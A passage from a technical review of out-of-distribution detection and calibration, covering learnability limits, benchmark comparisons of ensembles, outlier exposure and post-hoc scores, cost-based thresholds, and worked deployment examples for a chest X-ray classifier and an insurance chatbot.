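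The table summarizes their results for numerical inputs with two or more dimensions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

| Assumption | Learnable with a fixed sample size? | Learnable if the sample size can vary? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width | Only with a known limit on the spread of familiar inputs | Yes |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes gradually | Only with a known limit on the spread of familiar inputs | Yes |
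| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No | No |
| As above, and familiar inputs have a density | No | Yes |

The third row matters most for new classes that resemble the old ones, because it doesn't require a gap of fixed width. If the density of unfamiliar inputs changes only gradually and is zero at every familiar input, few unfamiliar inputs lie very close to a familiar one, so the algorithm can accept small areas around its training examples with little risk.

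For a convex region, the algorithm accepts everything between its training examples. This fails if nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a circle, because the shape drawn between finitely many points on the edge touches the edge only at those points. Requiring the familiar inputs to have a probability density rules this out, since the edge then contains almost none of them. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) proves a similar difference between fixed and variable sample sizes in the related problem of learning from positive examples alone.

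These results make the theory less pessimistic, but they are hard to use as a safety guarantee. The algorithm needs the width of the gap, or a limit on how quickly the density changes, and nobody can measure either without knowing the unfamiliar inputs. The sample size can also be enormous. Dividing each dimension into ten parts gives 100 cells in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten, and an image classifier may use 2,000 features. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their results still fall short of explaining why detectors work in practice. They suggest studying average cases, because nobody chooses benchmark images to defeat a detector.

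### What the limits mean for each remedy

The theory applies equally to both approaches. The algorithm A can be any procedure that turns familiar examples into a system, whether it changes the training or adds a score afterward. This includes a noise warm-up, an ensemble, an energy score and any combination of them. Adding a guardrail to a better-trained model may work well in practice, but it can't remove the worst case if both parts learned only from familiar data.

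Fang and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbor distance score is guaranteed to succeed with enough data if a gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the inputs lie in a bounded region, and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. But the gap has to exist in the features the score uses, and training a classifier can close it, as happened with the dogs and cats. Confidence may fail even when the gap is wide, because a ReLU network can become more confident far from its training data. Conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem either, because its guarantee assumes that new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration cases.

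The theorems don't apply directly to a language model that estimates whether its answer is right, because that estimate has a different target. But a similar limit probably applies, because graded answers on one subject don't determine how accurate the model will be on another.

### Information that would help

If the outliers used in training come from the same distribution as those the model meets in deployment, detection becomes an ordinary classification problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* notes that detectors trained on labeled outliers tend to do better, but that they need complete and relevant data. *AP-OOD* (2026) observes that such outliers are hard to find, which is why outlier exposure substitutes a large, varied collection. A training-time method can use these examples to change the model's features, but a post-hoc method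 can only use them to choose among existing features.

An operator can make some of the theoretical assumptions more realistic by controlling which inputs reach the model. For example, a clinic could accept only scans from one type of machine, with a fixed resolution and a recorded body part. This reduces the range of inputs without changing the model, but a new disease could still appear on a standard scan.

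**Unlabeled inputs from deployment.** Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a batch of new inputs could help estimate what share of them is unfamiliar. But if a fifth of this week's images look different, the cause could be a new camera or a new class. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that methods can't, in general, tell these causes apart without labels. *Removable Defects* (2026) finds that access to the test inputs can compensate for a detector's lack of capacity, but not for information it can't observe.

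Labeling a random sample of a deployed system's answers makes it possible to estimate the error rate without assuming what unfamiliar inputs look like. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would produce no errors in a sample that size only about 5% of the time. This estimate applies only while the mix of inputs stays the same. It also provides little information about rare cases, since a type of input that makes up 0.1% of the traffic has a 74% chance of not appearing in the sample.

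## Choosing an approach and combining the two

No approach can guarantee catching every unfamiliar input, but some fail much less often than others on the shifts that researchers have tested. The largest comparisons, which cover image classifiers, give good reasons to combine training-time uncertainty with post-hoc guardrails. They also provide evidence that a change in training can weaken a guardrail that used to work.

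### Ensembles and temperature scaling under growing shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of estimating uncertainty as test images became more distorted. The study applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The table gives the expected calibration error for the median distorted set and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded. Dropout here means switching off random units in the network and averaging 128 predictions for each image.

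| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling came close to the ensemble on the median CIFAR-10 set but fell well behind at the upper quartile. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals under medium or severe distortion, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from its size. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

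Ensembles aren't always better calibrated than a single network. On a dataset of online ads, Ovadia and colleagues replaced a growing share of the input categories with random ones. The median calibration error was 0.097 for a single network, 0.113 after temperature scaling and 0.100 for the ensemble. In a test on bacterial DNA, the classifier was trained on 10 classes of bacteria and also received sequences from 60 others. The ensemble did best, but its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

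Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don’t?*, tested MIMO, an alternative to an ensemble that uses less computation. MIMO trains one network to label several images at once. After training, the network receives copies of the same image and averages its predictions. They trained classifiers on 266 ImageNet classes and used 266 others as unfamiliar inputs, so the classifiers could not detect those inputs from differences between image collections. Of eight training methods, only MIMO systematically beat ordinary training followed by temperature scaling. With a large enough network, one MIMO classifier matched an ensemble of ordinary ones at detecting the new classes.

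### Training-time methods and post-hoc detectors

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 training-time and post-hoc methods on the same test sets. The table gives AUROCs for a few of them. LogitNorm is a training-time method that fixes the length of the logit vector, so the network can't reduce its loss just by making its logits larger.

| Method | Applied | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
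|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | After training | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| kNN | After training | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | After training | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| LogitNorm | In training | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Outlier exposure | In training | 0.95 | 0.96 | – | – |

Training-time methods did best on CIFAR-10, while a post-hoc score did best on ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison may be a little unfair to training-time methods because, when no finished network was available for a method, the researchers adapted an ordinary one for 30 passes over the data instead of training from scratch. They left out outlier exposure because it was hard to find training outliers that did not overlap with the test sets.

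Outlier exposure helped mainly when the training outliers resembled the test ones. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, it reached 0.88 on the near sets, compared with 0.81 for the best post-hoc score. One of those sets came from the same source as the training outliers, although they had no classes in common. On the far sets, outlier exposure reached 0.81 and the best post-hoc score reached 0.83. On the far sets for a 200-class version of ImageNet, outlier exposure did slightly worse (0.89) than using the highest class probability from a network trained without outliers (0.90). Outlier exposure also lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on all three datasets.

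Zhang and colleagues then added shifted images of the familiar classes to the familiar test images. Some were corrupted, some were in another style, and some came from a newer collection of photographs. The near AUROC on ImageNet fell by more than 10 points for most detectors, and from 0.76 to 0.61 for the detector that uses the classifier's highest probability. The researchers count a flag on a shifted image as a mistake because the image still shows a familiar class. But the classifier labeled only 54% of this mixed set correctly, compared with 76% of the original images, so many of those flags would be useful to an operator who wants to catch wrong answers.

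### How training changes a guardrail

Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 ImageNet classifiers, none of which had been trained to detect unfamiliar inputs. All used the ResNet-50 architecture and learned the same classes, so differences in detection came from how they were trained. The table averages the results of 21 post-hoc detectors. AugMix mixes several altered copies of each training image. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another.

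| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.889 | 3.5% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 | 1.9% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.841 | 20.4% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 | 18.8% |

AugMix and MixUp gave the same accuracy, but AugMix slightly improved detection and MixUp made it much worse, so a developer comparing accuracy alone would miss the difference. Two recipes from timm, a library of image models, both reached 80.1% accuracy, but their average AUROCs were 0.847 and 0.757.

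A more accurate classifier is not always better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, though engineers often assume it is. Among classifiers with accuracy up to 76.19%, that of the standard network, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38. Most of these classifiers had been weakened by adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Above 76.19%, the correlation was −0.08, too weak for accuracy to be a useful guide in either direction.

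Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to heavy regularization, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the highest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. The decline was largest for detectors that rely on particular activation patterns, such as ReAct and SCALE. The pairing of classifier and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. For classifiers trained in unusual ways, the researchers recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as kNN and GRAM.

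Different software can also change a detector's ranking. GRAM was among the weakest methods in OpenOOD, with a near-OOD AUROC of 0.62 on ImageNet, but among the most consistent in the later study. Krumpl and colleagues used code that follows the original method more closely, but they also added test sets, so the code may not account for the whole difference.

The best score also depends on the network's architecture. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tested 22 scores on convolutional networks and pretrained transformers. On both, scores based on class probabilities were best at catching errors on familiar images. For detecting new classes, convolutional networks did best with the energy score and highest logit on datasets close to the training data, and with scores that use the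 geometry of the features on more distant ones. Transformers often did best with scores that measure how much of an image's features lie outside the main directions in the training data.

They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a new classifier, using only measurements such as how tightly its training features cluster by class. This produced a shortlist of about eight detectors, which they scored by its best detector. When they moved from one type of convolutional network to another, the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible detector than any single fixed choice did. Much of this gain comes from having several detectors to choose from, because a random shortlist of the same length also beat the fixed choice. The improvement over a random shortlist was 36% to 65%. On transformers and a broader set of ImageNet models, the prediction did about as well as a random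 shortlist. Engineers therefore still need to test several detectors on their own classifier.

### Calibration when the hospital or scanner changes

Most of these studies used artificial distortions or new classes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts. Four tasks used medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides). The shifts included new scanners, patient populations and tissue-staining methods.

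They found that the best training-time method combined label smoothing with entropy regularization. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one, and entropy regularization rewards the network for spreading its probabilities. With C classes, the loss is

L = −Σₖ tₖ · log pₖ − α · entropy(p)

where tₖ is 1 − λ + λ/C for the correct class and λ/C for each of the others. They used λ = 0.05 and α = 0.1. With two classes, the target for the correct one is 97.5%, and the entropy term lowers the best output to about 96%. A network that got every familiar image right would therefore be about 4 points underconfident on them.

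Without post-hoc correction, models trained from scratch this way had the lowest calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two sets of everyday photographs, the error was half that of ordinary training. But after post-hoc correction, no special training loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy, so a team that plans to recalibrate its model anyway can skip the special loss.

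The best correction for a single model was also simple. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about one for every ten familiar images, to the data used for temperature scaling. This improved calibration under shift even for mammograms and tissue slides, which look nothing like the textures. It worked at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data.

The likely reason is that the outliers raise the temperature, which makes the model less confident on every input. That helps when a shift has made the model overconfident, but it can worsen calibration on familiar inputs, which happened on several tasks, including chest X-rays and retinal photographs.

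Averaging the predictions of three models in an ensemble improved calibration under shift whichever correction the researchers used, but adding texture photographs often made the ensembles worse. Averaging already lowers confidence, so lowering it further may make the ensemble underconfident. The best results came from fine-tuning large pretrained models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each and then averaging their predictions.

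These results concern calibration, so they don't show that the same models detect new classes well. Label smoothing is a form of regularization, like the methods that weakened detectors in the ResNet-50 study. A team that adopts it for better calibration should check that its detector still works.

### The remedies side by side

The table compares five common choices. Post-hoc scores include plain confidence, energy and feature distances.

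| | Outlier exposure | Ensemble of five | Trained confidence in a language model | Post-hoc score | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Slightly lower, sometimes much lower on shifted inputs | Usually higher | Roughly unchanged with RLCR | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Coverage | Depends on the threshold | Often higher for the same error rate | Depends on the threshold, or on training with GracefulRL | Loses some familiar inputs | Loses harmless requests that the guard blocks |
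| Data needed | Large, varied set of outliers | Only the training data | Questions with known answers | Familiar data, sometimes sample outliers | Labeled examples of what to block |
| Training cost | A few extra passes | Five times as much | A run of reinforcement learning | Little or none | Training a second model, or none if bought |
| Running cost | No increase | Five times as much | Longer responses | Often small, higher for neighbor searches | One more model call |
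| Ease of update | Requires retraining | Requires retraining all five | Requires retraining | Easy to replace or adjust | Easy to replace separately |
| Typical failure | Inputs unlike the training outliers | Errors that all five share | Confident errors on new subjects | New classes similar to known ones | Unfamiliar formats, languages or rules |

### The order of decisions

The choice of approach depends first on whether engineers can change the model's weights. If they can't, they can still choose between models, and should compare them on both accuracy and how well a guardrail works with each. If they can, ordinary training with a simple post-hoc score is a sensible baseline, because it requires few extra resources and the more elaborate training methods did not beat the best post-hoc scores on ImageNet.

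The choice then depends on whether the team has realistic outliers, meaning examples from the same source as the unfamiliar inputs it expects. If it does, outlier exposure is worth trying, as long as the team keeps some kinds of outlier out of training for the final test. A team with only unlabeled inputs from the deployment can try confidence minimization. Unrelated images are still useful for temperature scaling of a single model, but the team should check how this affects calibration on familiar inputs.

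The choice also depends on what kind of shift is likely. A post-hoc score is a reasonable choice for far outliers, such as a photograph of a room sent to a skin cancer classifier. For a skin disease that resembles the known ones, labeled examples of it or more human review will probably help more than another score. If only the camera changes and the labels stay the same, the goal should be to keep the model accurate and calibrated, because a detector that rejects every picture from the new camera makes the system useless for those pictures.

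The cost of an error sets the threshold through Chow's rule, and also affects whether an expensive remedy is worthwhile. Suppose running one network costs 0.1 cents per image, so an ensemble of five adds 0.4 cents. If an error costs $80, the ensemble pays for itself by preventing one error in every 20,000 images. If an error costs 10 cents, it has to prevent one in every 25.

Finally, engineers should find out who will handle the rejected inputs and how many they can handle each day. This limit may rule out the threshold engineers would choose based on costs alone. If nobody can review rejected inputs, improving accuracy is more useful than improving rejection, so pretraining or an ensemble usually helps more than another detector.

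### A hospital that trains its own classifier

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to find signs of disease on chest X-rays. The hospital processes 400 scans a day, and its radiologists have time to check 40 of them. Half of the scans will soon come from a new scanner.

The team can change the weights, so it fine-tunes three copies of a pretrained image model, applies temperature scaling to each and averages their outputs. The hospital's archive also contains X-rays of hands, knees and other body parts, and the team could use some of these as realistic outliers for outlier exposure and compare the result with the plain ensemble. The comparison should include accuracy on images from the new scanner, since outlier exposure lowered accuracy on shifted images by more than 10% in Li and colleagues' experiments.

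For a chest X-ray classifier, an X-ray of a hand is a far outlier, and the team can catch most such scans by checking the recorded body part and adding a feature-distance score. A chest X-ray showing a lung disease missing from the training data is a near outlier, so radiologists should also check a random sample of accepted scans, and the team should not rely on the classifier alone for patients at high risk of such diseases.

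The new scanner may cause the most trouble. Suppose the distance score flags 2% of scans from the old scanner but 40% of those from the new one. With 200 scans a day from each, it would flag 4 + 80 = 84 a day, more than twice what the radiologists can check. If the classifier is accurate on a labeled sample from the new scanner, the team can add features from that machine's scans to the stored set. Otherwise, the team needs to retrain the classifier, because suppressing the flags would let its errors through.

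Suppose the flag rate then falls to 2% for both scanners, or 8 scans a day. The radiologists can check 40 scans a day, which leaves room for 32 with low confidence. If an error costs $400 and a review costs $20, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold at 95%. If another 60 scans a day fall below that threshold, the radiologists would have 68 to check, so the hospital would need more reviewers or a lower threshold.

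### A language model behind a provider's interface

Suppose an insurance company answers customers' questions with a language model that it can reach only through a provider's interface. The company can't read the model's internal features or train it with RLCR or GracefulRL, so it has to rely on stated confidence, repeated sampling and separate checks. It should collect several hundred real questions, have staff check the model's answers, and measure which signals separate right answers from wrong ones.

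Suppose a wrong answer costs $40 and a review by a staff member, who is always right, costs $4. The model should then answer when it has more than a 90% chance of being right. On 500 test questions, the model gets 60 wrong. For each question, the company samples ten extra answers at one cent each and checks whether they agree.

| Sampled answers | Questions | Wrong | Average cost of answering | Cost of review |
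|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 400 | 20 | $2 | $4 |
| Disagree | 100 | 40 | $16 | $4 |

The company should answer the first group and review the second. This costs $800 for the remaining errors, $400 for reviews and $50 for the extra samples, or $1,250 in total. Answering everything would cost $2,400, and reviewing everything would cost $2,000.

More samples are unlikely to catch the 20 errors on which all the answers agree, but a second model that compares each answer with the text of the customer's policy might. Suppose this check catches 10 of the 20 errors but also flags 20 right answers. The 30 extra reviews cost $120 and prevent $400 in errors, so the check is worth adding if the extra model calls cost less than $280.

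The company may also need a guard model for abusive or harmful requests, and it should test the guard in every language its customers use. Questions about a product launched last week are harder because both models may rely on old information. The company can use keywords to send these questions to staff until it has checked enough answers.

### Testing a combination

To find out whether two remedies work well together, engineers should test the system with neither, with each one alone and with both. Zhang and colleagues did this for AugMix and ASH on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROCs they measured on near outliers.

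| Training | Highest probability | ASH |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.760 | 0.782 |
| AugMix | 0.775 | 0.822 |

ASH alone added about 0.021 and AugMix alone 0.015, but together they added 0.061, reaching 0.822, the best result in the comparison. The researchers suggest that varied training images make the network rely less on misleading details, so unfamiliar images activate it less strongly. Anudeep and Sundaresan similarly argue that training can structure a network's features in a way that improves post-hoc detectors.

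Other combinations do worse than their parts, which testing each part separately would not reveal. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, a variant of MixUp called RegMixup raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3%. It also raised near AUROC from 0.833 to 0.841 when the highest probability was used as the score, but lowered it from 0.824 to 0.794 when ASH was used.

Combining several post-hoc scores can also help, since they miss different inputs. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that combining recent scores with methods that limit the features outperformed existing post-hoc methods on CIFAR and ImageNet. Such a comparison is fair only if every system answers the same share of familiar inputs. Two detectors that each reject 5% of familiar inputs can together reject up to 10%, so a combination may catch more errors only because it rejects more. Setting each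 detector to reject 2.5% keeps the total at or below 5%.

Engineers should also test the systems on the same inputs and count the errors that only one of them accepts. Suppose one system accepts 30 errors and a combined system accepts 20. If both accept 15 of the same errors, the first system has 15 errors of its own and the combined system has 5. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the systems were equally good. If they share only 5 errors, the split is 25 to 15, and the chance rises to about 15%, so the team would need more data.

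The test should report familiar, shifted, near and far inputs separately, because a good average can hide unfamiliar inputs that both checks miss.

### Revalidating after every retraining

A guardrail is fitted to one version of a model, so its threshold may be wrong for the next version even if the inputs haven't changed. Suppose the energy scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 8.7 rejects 5% of them. If retraining with stronger regularization lowers the average to 8 and the standard deviation to 1.5, the old threshold will reject 68% of familiar inputs.

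Operators would quickly notice that. A change in the other direction is more dangerous because it produces fewer flags. If the average rises to 16 and the standard deviation stays at 2, the old threshold rejects almost no familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input whose score rises from 6 to 10 would also get through. The new model might be more accurate on the usual test set, so a standard accuracy check would not reveal the problem.

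Choosing a new threshold may not be enough. MixUp and CutMix made familiar and unfamiliar images harder to separate, and no threshold can undo that. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues argue that post-hoc detectors can't repair errors made in training, so when a model that keeps learning new classes forgets old ones, its detector gets worse too.

After each retraining, engineers should recompute any stored statistics, choose a new threshold on familiar data and repeat the tests on shifted, near and far inputs. The tests should include at least one other detector in case the current one no longer suits the model. A customer of a language model provider should rerun its set of questions with checked answers whenever the provider changes the model. If the old threshold accepted 80% of those questions before an update and 95% afterward, the new model's answers are more consistent or more confident,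 but the customer must compare them with the checked answers to find out whether they are more accurate.

Teams should store each version of a model with its detector, statistics and threshold so that they can restore the whole system if an update goes wrong. Restoring only the old model would leave it with a guardrail fitted to the new one.
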